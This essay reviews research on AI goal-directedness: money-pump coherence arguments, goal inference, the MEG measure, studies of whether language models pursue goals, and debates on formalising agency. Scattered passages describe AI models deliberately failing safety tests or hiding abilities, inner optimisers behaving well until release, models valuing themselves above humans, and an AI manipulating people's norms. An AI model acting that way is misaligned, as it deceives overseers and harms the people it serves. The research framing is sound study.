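| 1 | apple and £1 | banana | £9 |
| 2 | banana and £1 | peach | £8 |
| 3 | peach and £1 | apple | £7 |

A trader might prefer a banana to an apple, a peach to a banana and an apple to a peach, and pay £1 for each swap it prefers. If it starts with an apple and £10, after three trades it has an apple again and only £7. After ten trades it has a banana and no money, although after the first trade it had a banana and £9. Economists call this a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to score banana above apple, peach above banana and apple above peach, which would put apple above itself.

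*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) considers records of what a shopper bought at various prices. The records contain no money pump exactly when every purchase can be explained as maximising some well-behaved utility function minus the money spent. For example, a shopper who buys three coffees when they cost £2 and one when they cost £1 spends £7, but she could have bought the same four coffees for £5 by buying one at £2 and three at £1. Her choices contain a money pump because a trader could buy two coffees at £1 and sell them to her at £2, making £2.

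Levine suggests that competition may weed out agents that lose money in this way, leaving those that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them to be. Tarsney mentions a similar argument that optimisation during training removes whatever leads to sure losses. He is sceptical of it, although his own theorems assume that agents maximise expected utility.

### Preferences with gaps

Much of the scepticism concerns completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Johan Gustafsson's version of the coherence arguments as the most extensive. Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue for completeness, then uses completeness to derive the other three conditions, so those derivations fail if the argument for completeness does.

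Suppose you can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Tokyo, and a small change in salary wouldn't settle it. You might swap the Paris job for the Tokyo one, then swap back to the Paris job at £1,000 a year less, which leaves you worse off than when you started. You can avoid this without ranking the cities if you never accept anything worse than an option you have already turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) worked out a rule for sequences of choices that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps. Such an agent is as hard to exploit as the financial market that Wentworth studied and, like the market, need not have a utility function over the things it trades.

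The paper adds, citing Bales (2023), that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have drawbacks and bring limited benefits. An agent with limited computing power may lose more by making all its preferences consistent than by making an occasional bad trade. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which defends building systems with constraints they never trade away, also objects that coherence arguments assume training rewards a system only for the value of outcomes, when developers could instead reward it for keeping to its constraints.

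It still seems reasonable to expect a capable AI to avoid a series of trades that would obviously leave it with what it started with and less money. Expecting it to have a single goal that explains everything it does is a much stronger assumption.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even the fruit trader has a utility function, if we let the function score whole histories instead of fruit and money. Suppose it gives one point to the history in which the trader pays for ten swaps and ends up with only a banana, and zero to every other history. The trader is then a perfect maximiser, by the same method that made the stone on the hillside optimal. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* calls such descriptions trivial.

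This weakens the money pump argument as well. If the trader cares about histories, it paid £10 for exactly the sequence of swaps it wanted, and nobody exploited it. We can call the trades a loss only because we have already assumed that it cares about fruit and money and not about the order in which they change hands. A coherence argument therefore needs a list of the outcomes that matter, and we can't get that list from the argument itself.

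We also can't predict whether an agent will seek power just from knowing that it maximises some utility function over histories. For example, a robot that shuts itself down at noon every day maximises a function that gives one point for doing so, and it has no reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off at noon.

### Goals and mistakes

Even if we consider only sensible goals, a person's behaviour can fit more than one of them. A woman who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this problem by splitting a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,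 π = *p*(*R*).

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out a single goal, and three trivial explanations fit anyone:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- At each moment she gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the highest immediate reward.
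- At each moment she gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the lowest immediate reward.

A perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* act alike in every situation, because minimising cancels the minus sign. The same cancellation works for an imperfect planner. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every state.

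Choosing the simplest explanation, measured by program length, doesn't help either. In the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. A short extra program then turns the behaviour into any of the three trivial explanations. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra program takes a thousand, each trivial explanation takes at most 1,001,000 bits.

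They expect the explanation that people would find sensible to be longer, because it has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a sensible explanation has to include that difference. This part of the case is a conjecture supported by examples. The part about simplicity also depends on the choice of programming language, as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does.

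People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation alone about what people are likely to want and how they go wrong. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them would be enough for a machine to learn what people want.

Our assumptions about people may not work for AI. When a person fails an exam, we usually infer that they couldn't answer the questions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an AI with a bad goal might fail a safety test because failing is useful to it. Inferring a goal from behaviour also depends on what we assume about beliefs. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain or want shade. Levine notes that we can't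 recover both a goal and a world model from behaviour without further assumptions.

### How much a goal helps prediction

Researchers usually deal with this problem either by looking inside the system for signs of the goal or by restricting which utility functions count. They can penalise complicated functions, as Orseau and colleagues do, or exclude those that score the system's own actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) allow the second restriction in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function *U*.

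They compare two predictions of each choice. The first treats all *n* options as equally likely. The second assumes a noisy maximiser, which chooses option *a* with probability

$$P_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta E[U \mid a]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta E[U \mid a']}}$$

The number β is how reliably the maximiser picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. This formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the ways of choosing that achieve a given expected utility, it is the most random, so it adds no other assumptions about the system. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the advantage of the second prediction over the first, using whichever β predicts best. For a single decision,

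$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta \, E\left[\log_2 P_\beta(a)\right] - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}$$

where the average is over the choices that the system actually makes. For several decisions, the advantages add up.

A mouse has cheese on one side and nothing on the other. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting noisy maximiser has β ≈ 1.10 and also goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The average log probability it gives the mouse's choices is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or −0.469 bits, compared with −1 bit for random choice. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.531 bits per choice. A mouse that reached the cheese half the time would score 0, one that reached it 80 per cent of the time 0.278, and one that never missed 1.

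We can read the score as evidence. Twenty choices by the 90 per cent mouse give about 10.6 bits, which favours the noisy maximiser over random choice by around 1,600 to one. The score doesn't change if we double every utility, and it is zero for anything the system can't affect.

The restriction on utility functions rules out rewarding a system for whatever it does, but it isn't very strict. A stone on a smooth slope gets the maximum score if an observer treats the direction it rolls as a choice and low ground as the target.

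### What the measure cannot see

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.531, because the best β is then negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could attach a minus sign to such scores. That would distinguish the two mice, but it wouldn't show whether the second one dislikes cheese or is looking for it in the wrong place.

The measure also can't reliably separate ends from means. If a system's choices affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. This lets an observer look for signs of a goal without waiting a week, but a step towards the goal can score as high as the goal itself.

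Even the content of a goal can be misidentified. MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent that crosses a small windy grid to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. When they extended the goal area from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for its true reward fell, because more ways of behaving succeeded. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the function that predicted it best rewarded only those squares.

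Observers also have to choose what to measure. A mouse heading for a warm patch of floor that nobody has recorded may score close to zero for cheese, even though it has a definite goal. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

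Finally, the score only describes behaviour in the situations that observers sampled, so an inner optimiser that behaves well until its release would score highly for the goal it displays. MacDermott and colleagues think that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might expose some false goals, and that reading the algorithm inside a network could do better. They consider the second approach too immature to rely on.

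### Do language models try?

MEG mixes up effort and ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may do its best and still miss the cheese one time in five. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has for the goal it receives:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

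The models manipulate imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically wrong by 0.8 centimetres. Averaging 16 readings reduces the error to 0.2 centimetres. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17.3 centimetres and it actually reaches 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of a possible 2.3 centimetres over that average, so its score is about 0.65.

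To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues test it on each part of the task separately, such as finding the height of one block, and then simulate 10,000 attempts that use those skills in full. In other tasks, the model must build two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, one action in five goes wrong at random, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt the work. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

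Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, said it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. They ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting property of each model.

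All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. They also cover only the goal in the prompt. The missing measurements may even be a sign of another goal that the models learned in training, such as keeping answers short, but the score doesn't identify that goal. It can also miss deliberate failure, because a model that hid its ability in both the separate tests and the main task would look weak but could still get a full score for effort.

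### Are their preferences consistent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, study the preferences that language models express when the prompt doesn't give them any. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 models pairs of these descriptions and made them choose one from each pair by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent.

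They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a spread σ, and looked for the values that best fitted the answers. The choice between *x* and *y* then depends on the gap between their averages, relative to the two spreads combined:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing *x* is Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is one unit better on average and both spreads are one unit, a model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

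The models' answers could have failed to fit a utility function, so this result isn't trivial in the way that utility functions over histories are. If a model chose at random between every pair of outcomes, a quarter of all sets of three would form a circle of preferences, like the trader's preferences over fruit. For the largest models the proportion was below 1 per cent, and larger models also gave more decisive answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models acquire value systems as they grow. They report some alarming examples, including cases in which a model values itself above humans.

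A rate below 1 per cent is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because the coherence arguments concern an opponent who searches for the exceptions. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so even if only one in a thousand forms a circle, a hostile trader has more than 20,000 money pumps to find.

The larger doubt is whether the answers show what the model wants. A novelist could answer the same questions for a character, with hardly any circular preferences, and have no wish to bring about what the character wants. Language models learn from human writing, in which people's preferences are mostly consistent, so a model that predicts this writing well may likewise give consistent answers without wanting the outcomes it chooses. The outcomes are states of the world, as Tarsney's argument requires, but the argument also requires the model to act on its ranking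 when it has the chance, and choosing between two lettered answers doesn't test that.

### Looking inside

Arghal and colleagues try to separate a model's goals from its mistakes by finding out what it believes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to walk to a goal square. It made the best possible move 97 per cent of the time on 7×7 grids and 79 per cent on 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

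They then trained a small neural network to identify what each square contained from the model's internal activity, which turned out to hold a rough map of the grid. The network was right for about 70 per cent of squares, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler method in one of the same settings. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two steps on average.

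On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map recovered from the model's activity. Those moves look like sensible steps towards the goal by a model with a mistaken picture of the grid. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks this kind of information. But with only four directions to choose from, some bad moves will be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also accounted for slightly more of the model's moves overall than the recovered map did, 87 per cent against 82. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal reversed this, though each extra position makes it easier for a move to count as right.

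It is also uncertain whether the model uses the map to choose its moves. Altering its activity in a single layer, at the points where the researchers had read the map, didn't change the moves. They had to alter every layer at once to have an effect. They also knew what to look for, because they had written the goal into the prompt.

### Goals that nobody assigned

One part of this experiment comes closer to an unassigned goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. If we treat each run as a two-way choice, the MEG towards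 the key is about 0.09 bits. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose their own goals in a learning task borrowed from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The pattern in the models' choices therefore came from the models and not from the instructions, although the researchers designed the task and caution that nobody has yet confirmed the findings in practical settings.

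A tendency to seek keys and a habit of repeating what works are both real, but neither is a goal in the sense that Tarsney's argument requires. To find such a goal, a tester would have to set up a situation where the assigned task and the suspected goal require different actions, then check that the model kept finding new ways to pursue that goal as circumstances changed. The model would also have to be unaware of the test or indifferent to it. Kenton and colleagues' mouse example shows how such a test could work when the experimenter already suspects that the goal is cheese. Someone inspecting a trained AI for an inner optimiser usually has no list of candidate goals, and none of the measures tried on language models so far can produce one.

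## Whether agency and values can be formalised, and whether thinking alone can do it

Researchers have proposed many definitions of optimisers, agents and goals, but they still disagree about cases as simple as a thermostat. They may not have found the right definitions yet, or there may be none, in which case the search will keep producing formulas that fit some cases and fail on others. Among those who expect to find the right definitions, some think mathematics and reflection are enough, while others think researchers have to test their ideas on real agents as they go.

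### Crabs, ghosts and proteins

One commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post asked why anyone should expect useful true names to exist, and gave examples of what could go wrong, while admitting that most were bad. The first was protein folding, where a clean, true theory wasn't enough to make reliable predictions. A protein is a chain of molecules that folds into a particular shape. Physicists have long had equations for the forces involved, but biologists couldn't reliably predict the shapes until DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a neural network, to do it.

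The second was a formal account of agents that build successors, in which an agent has to prove things about its successor's behaviour. The commenter accepted it as a true name but pointed out that people don't care whether an agent can produce such proofs. The commenter also doubted that "crab" or "ghost" has a true name, because crab-like bodies have evolved several times from different ancestors and ghosts don't exist.

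Another commenter replied that concepts usually look messy until somebody clarifies them. Newton's early notes on optics mostly list facts he had noticed, and we can tell which ones mattered only in hindsight. Nobody tries to understand how new species arise by working up from particles, even though the laws of particle physics govern that process too. Even randomness can be described precisely, since Kolmogorov complexity gives an exact meaning to the claim that a string of digits has no pattern. The commenter agreed that "crab" is a poor candidate, and thought "how crab-like things use abstractions to achieve their goals" a better one.

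The protein example is less damaging than it first seems, because the question of which shape a chain settles into was always clear enough, and only the answer was hard to compute. The equivalent for agency would be a correct definition of a goal that gave nobody a practical way to find one in a neural network. That would disappoint someone trying to inspect a network, but it would at least settle what a trained goal detector should detect.

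### Messy descriptions and messy things

A more persistent critic thought that human values are messy and that any pointer to them would be messy too. He regarded some of his own intuitions as real values and others as biases, but had no tidy rule for telling them apart. Wentworth replied that anyone who hadn't yet found the true name would be in the same position, so this is little evidence that the values themselves are messy.

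Wentworth gave the example of nails. What makes a nail valuable is fairly complicated, but competition between makers with reputations to protect produces good nails without anyone writing the value down. Economists can also use the mathematics of competitive markets to predict when this will fail, for instance when a factory owner is clever enough to get round the market. He suspects that most people before the mid-twentieth century would have called markets inherently messy.

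His own experience was in systems biology, the study of how the parts of living things work together. As an undergraduate he argued with his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology was too messy. He now thinks he was completely wrong, and that other subjects that look obviously too messy keep turning out not to be. He accepts that if many clever people with strong incentives failed to find a true name, that would be evidence against his view. But he thinks such evidence is rare because so few people have the skill to find one.

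This makes his position hard to test. Another commenter pointed out that a believer can always blame a failure on a poor description. The critic added that even if people could explain everything a cell does, the explanations together would be far more complicated than anything in basic physics.

Wentworth also sketched an argument, which he called more debatable, that a messy world is in an important sense impossible. He suggested that anything without a simple structure looks like noise, which is also simple to describe. For example, if a storm turns left or right depending on whether the total number of butterfly wing flaps in the world is odd or even, someone who has counted every flap but one still can't predict the turn better than chance. To almost everyone, then, the storm's direction is random, and "random, with equal chances" is a very short description.

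The critic replied that an untidy room isn't random, because it has plenty of structure that people just don't find easy to use. Another commenter suspected that the argument fails when something is optimising. In the butterfly example, someone who knew the count and controlled the last flap could send the storm wherever they liked. We can safely treat details as noise only if nothing is selecting among them, and alignment researchers worry about situations where something is.

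The critic then offered a picture of what the two of them disagreed about. Take a string of a billion bits, and suppose that it can be compressed to 100 million. There are several ways the compressed version might look:

- A few simple rules account for most of the pattern, and the rest is a long list of corrections.
- A few simple rules do some of the work, slightly more complicated ones do more, and so on for as long as anyone has the patience to look.
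- Simple rules do very little, and most of the compressed version is tangled code in which changing a few bits would change the output completely.

The search for true names assumes something like the first. Wentworth thought the comparison was good and had considered using it himself. But he pointed out that a program nobody can shorten is itself a string of random bits, except for a portion about as long as the program needed to run it. So he still saw only structure and noise, with no third ingredient.

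"Random" here means only that no shorter description exists, and random bits can still be important. No rule generates the numbers in a telephone directory, but a caller needs every digit. What a particular person loves may also be a mass of facts that follow from nothing simpler and that an AI must get right. Wentworth could accept this, since he would settle for a pointer, and a rule for finding the right directory can be much shorter than the directory.

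### Preferences that do not fit together

A further objection is that there may be no right target for an AI to aim at. One commenter described his preferences as the product of his genes and about 38 years of experience. They are inconsistent and easy to manipulate, they give no sensible answer in unfamiliar situations, and they might involve things that don't exist, such as ghosts. The phrase "this man's preferences right now" is enough to point at them, but an AI couldn't simply satisfy them. If it goes by what he wants now, it has to deal with the contradictions. If it aims for him to be pleased with the result afterwards, it can achieve that by brainwashing him.

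Another commenter suggested a compromise. The AI imagines small variations on what you would do without its help, predicts how much you would approve of each one both now and afterwards, and uses the lower rating. On a ten-point scale, a plan that you would rate 9 now and 3 later scores 3, so the AI would prefer a plan that you would rate 6 now and 7 later, which scores 6. The commenter immediately saw that this could fail, because a plan might turn you into a different person in some way you couldn't foresee, and both versions of you would approve. The first commenter expected that fixing all such flaws would produce something rather messy.

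For groups of people there are actual proofs that some tidy concepts fail. The simplest is due to the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | beach | city | mountains |
| Ben | city | mountains | beach |
| Cat | mountains | beach | city |

Two of the three prefer the beach to the city, two prefer the city to the mountains, and two prefer the mountains to the beach. If we define what the group wants by majority vote, its preferences are circular, like those of the trader who kept paying to swap fruit. A commenter who had spent a lot of time on collective values told Wentworth that most of what is known about them consists of negative results like this one, but still thought that people willing to give up the naive concept of something like democracy could find a robust definition of it.

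A proof like Condorcet's can settle a dispute about how messy a concept is, which examples can't do, but nobody has such a proof for agency. The closest result is probably the theorem that any measure of optimisation meeting six reasonable conditions is just expected utility on a new scale, and researchers can avoid this conclusion by rejecting one of the conditions.

### Manipulation and free will

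In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that some concepts may be simple only because people have a mistaken picture of the world. He works on making a future AI with brain-like motivations safe. One motive in his plan is to make people feel more pleasure and less displeasure. That motive alone might lead the AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, so he adds a second, to respect people's preferences and norms. He worries that the AI would then satisfy both by gradually changing the norms until people approved of the drips. A robust definition of manipulation might prevent this.

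Byrnes first asks what people ordinarily mean by the word. When you watch someone reach for a cup of coffee, you can't predict every movement, but you can predict that they will drink it. You explain this by saying that they want the coffee, and you treat the wanting as if nothing caused it. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, you trace the press back to Bob's will, not yours. Manipulation is simple to define in these terms, as somebody else's will being the ultimate cause of what you did. Empowerment, responsibility and corrigibility are about as simple.

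Nobody's will is an ultimate cause, because wants have causes of their own, such as the hormone an empty stomach releases. An AI that gets better at predicting people will find more of these causes, and Byrnes expects it to have less and less use for a distinction between what people freely choose and what circumstances make them do. He adds that people tend to call influence "advice" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

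He then looks for a replacement and finds problems with each candidate:

- An AI could avoid changing what people want, compared with what they would want if it did nothing. But telling someone a plain fact can change what they want.
- We could call people agents when we can predict their results but not their methods. Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still pass, as long as their plans for making them were clever enough.
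- An AI could be indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes finds this close to the ordinary idea, but he needs an AI that can explain difficult truths, and he doubts that it could do so without caring whether anyone understood. Changing people's beliefs tends to change their desires as well.
- An AI could steer people towards whatever they would conclude after unlimited reflection. He thinks this is worth considering, but he doesn't know how to train an AI to want it, or whether such reflection has a definite result.

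His current guess is that none of these concepts has a true name, or at least not one that would help with alignment.

People manage to be helpful while believing in free will, and perhaps an AI could too, but Byrnes worries that it would make its serious plans with its most accurate model of people, which would not include the concept of "manipulation". He compares this to how the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night. The illusion wouldn't stop him from working at NASA, because he would calculate the moon's orbit by other means. Humans who become good at influencing others aren't a reassuring example, since they usually think of what they do as inspiration or leadership.

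One reader of a draft argued that corrigibility must have a true name. A general problem solver divides large problems into smaller ones. If the part of your mind working out how to dry a sweater could take over the part thinking about how to look nice tonight, you would put more thought into drying and might go out in a dry sweater that had shrunk. A mind whose parts kept doing this couldn't carry out complicated plans. Any very capable AI must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and the reader guessed that different minds would arrive at much the same one. The reader admitted that the argument doesn't show what that solution is.

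Byrnes doubts that brains have separate parts of this kind. In his view, someone drying a sweater keeps the evening in mind throughout. Another commenter noted that the same rewards train a person's main goals and subgoals. This makes it harder to apply the argument to an AI and its supervisor, who may not share an interest in the final result as parts of one mind do.

Byrnes's case is strongest as a review of definitions that don't work. Although the everyday idea rests on a mistake, it could still have a sound replacement. Intuitive physics is also mistaken in places, but he acknowledges that many of its ideas correspond roughly to concepts in real physics. His argument also concerns how an AI should treat people, so even if he is right, "optimiser" and "goal" could still have true names that help someone inspect a trained network.

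### Momentum or fitness

According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 to name a way of thinking he distrusted. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write a short equation for momentum and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't calculate an organism's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment.

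Ngo listed some ideas that come naturally to realists, including that there is an ideal theory of how to make decisions and that contradictory preferences are bad even if they never seem to do any harm. A friend told him that accepting a contradiction in his moral views was like accepting that 51 is prime. Ngo answered that morality is more like taste in food. He was optimistic about describing things mathematically in general, but less so about intelligence, because human minds and neural networks both look messy.

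One commenter defended realism by imagining two groups of astronomers. One insists that planets move in circles because circles are simple, and the other says that nature is too complicated for any such rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors will eventually get it right, because the second group has nothing to try next. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe and impossible to experiment on. People who study happiness or why new companies succeed can make progress by trying things, while theorists in those subjects might spend years on elegant equations that depend on unjustified simplifications.

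His example of fitness may support the realists more than he intended. Biologists can't work out fitness from an organism's parts, but once they have measured it they can calculate a great deal. If a mutation gives bacteria 10 per cent more offspring in each generation than their rivals, then in the simplest model it will spread from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 48 generations. Goals could turn out to be similar, in that researchers might have exact theorems about what a system with a given goal will do but no formula for finding the goal in the system's weights.

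*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) finds a similar division throughout AI research. Realists see intelligence as a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists see many capacities with no common scale. One of the paper's examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. This works well in an empty desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist would say that ants and humans have different solutions to the same problem, which is to find a good path under uncertainty. A pluralist would say that this shared problem exists only in the mind of the person studying them.

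Both views have problems. The realists' general problem has to allow for the terrain and for what the animal can sense and remember, so it may not be as general as it sounds. Pluralism seems to imply that every strategy that keeps an animal alive counts as intelligent, and Oldenburg and colleagues point out that calling a strategy intelligent would then be uninformative.

The disagreement about rationality is poorly defined, which is why the wiki page adds "something like" to its title. One reviewer of Ngo's essay thought giving up realism wouldn't much change their view of theoretical alignment research. By 2020, Ngo preferred to say that the dispute was about how much we can learn about the AIs we are worried about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence.

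In a 2025 comment on Altair's *Agent Foundations*, Ngo wrote that his position had since shifted dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he used to criticise. He thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he adds that the principles of agency are "scale-free", and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical alignment work, and vice versa.

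He gives no argument for the change in his comment, so it shows only that an informed critic can change his mind. His view also differs from Altair's. Someone who expects to learn about agency from economies and governments believes in clean principles but still wants a lot of evidence.

### Mathematics without experiments

Altair spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. When people ask what experiments he plans to do, he feels as if they were asking why he hasn't soldered together a prototype. A chemist needs experiments because everyday experience fits many different theories of matter, but Altair believes that decades of living among agents have given him all the information he needs about them, and that he only lacks an understanding of it.

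He has two further reasons. First, powerful agents don't exist yet, and he expects them to be deadly by default, so nobody should build one just to study it. Second, when he wrote this in August 2025, he thought existing AI models didn't show the behaviour he wanted to explain. Models have since become able to work on much longer tasks, which weakens the second reason.

Altair's precedent is computability theory, the study of what a machine can and can't calculate. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed list of rules. The definition doesn't mention what the machine is made of. Altair argues that once people had it, they could find out a great deal about computation without checking anything against the world. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have done the same in the nineteenth century if they had needed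 to, without inventing the transistor. He adds that people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

Several commenters doubted that agency could be formalised as smoothly as computation. One quoted the AI researcher Conor Leahy, who contrasts computation with consciousness, where it isn't clear that people are talking about one coherent thing. The commenter suggested that computation may be nearly unique in how well it can be formalised. Assuming that agency is like computation in this respect takes the disputed point for granted.

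One reason to trust Turing's definition of computation is that Alonzo Church's quite different definition, based on rules for rewriting formulas, covers exactly the same functions. When definitions with different starting points agree, they probably describe something real. Definitions of an agent have not agreed in this way, even about whether a trained network like AlphaGo's counts as one. Secrecy also has a clean definition, but none of the concepts that have been successfully formalised looks much like agency.

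A theory can also be precise but describe the wrong thing. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a 2026 post still being revised, distinguishes four levels at which people define computation: what an ideal machine can compute, how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, what is practical in a universe like ours, and what actual computers do. Theorists usually count a method as practical if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. By that rule, a method that takes 10³⁰ steps for each item is practical, even though a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 30 trillion years for the first item. The post raises the question of which level a theory of agency would belong to. A theory of ideal machines might be correct but explain little about any AI that people could build.

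The same post suggests that critics should try to prove that agent foundations can't succeed, as Immanuel Kant tried to do for arguments that God exists. Kant listed every kind of definition he thought possible and argued that none contained enough to support a proof. Trying this for agency might work, or it might turn up a kind of definition nobody had tried.

### What Turing was trying to do

Altair also claimed that Turing studied computation so that people could build better computers, not as pure mathematics for its own sake. Two commenters questioned this. One thought that Turing's practical work on computers came out of his theory, not the other way round. The other remembered from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had designed the theory to solve the *Entscheidungsproblem*, a question in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident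 and welcomed the point.

The commenters are almost certainly right. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* addresses Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any statement in a certain formal language, whether it follows from the rules of logic. Turing proved that none could. General-purpose electronic computers did not exist in 1936, and a "computer" in the paper is a person who calculates with pencil and paper.

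This mistake does not undermine Altair's claim about method, because Turing did reach his definition by thinking carefully about something familiar, a person doing sums, without experiments. But it does weaken the comparison with agent foundations researchers, who want to solve a practical problem. Turing was answering a question that mathematicians had already stated fairly clearly, and engineers later found the answer useful, so his success isn't an example of someone setting out to meet a practical need by thought alone.

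### Which successes people remember

Altair's most persistent critic, an anonymous commenter, argued that stories like Turing's give a false impression. People remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. They also remember that Albert Einstein was sure of his theory of gravity before astronomers tested it, but most physics didn't happen like that. For every simple theory that fits the world, there are many equally elegant ones that don't, and a mathematician can't tell them apart by proving theorems.

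A defender of the field replied with a list of scientific ideas that began with thinking, including Galileo's concept of velocity at an instant, Claude Shannon's information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be a crystal without a repeating pattern. She also pointed out that most experiments, like most theories, are forgotten. Even if only a few theories succeed, those few may account for much of the progress in science.

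The critic answered that scientists went on to test these ideas, and corrected or dropped the ones that failed. Both have a point, but about different stages of the work. The list is good evidence that people can find an important concept by thinking, but not that they could have known which of their concepts were important without looking at the world.

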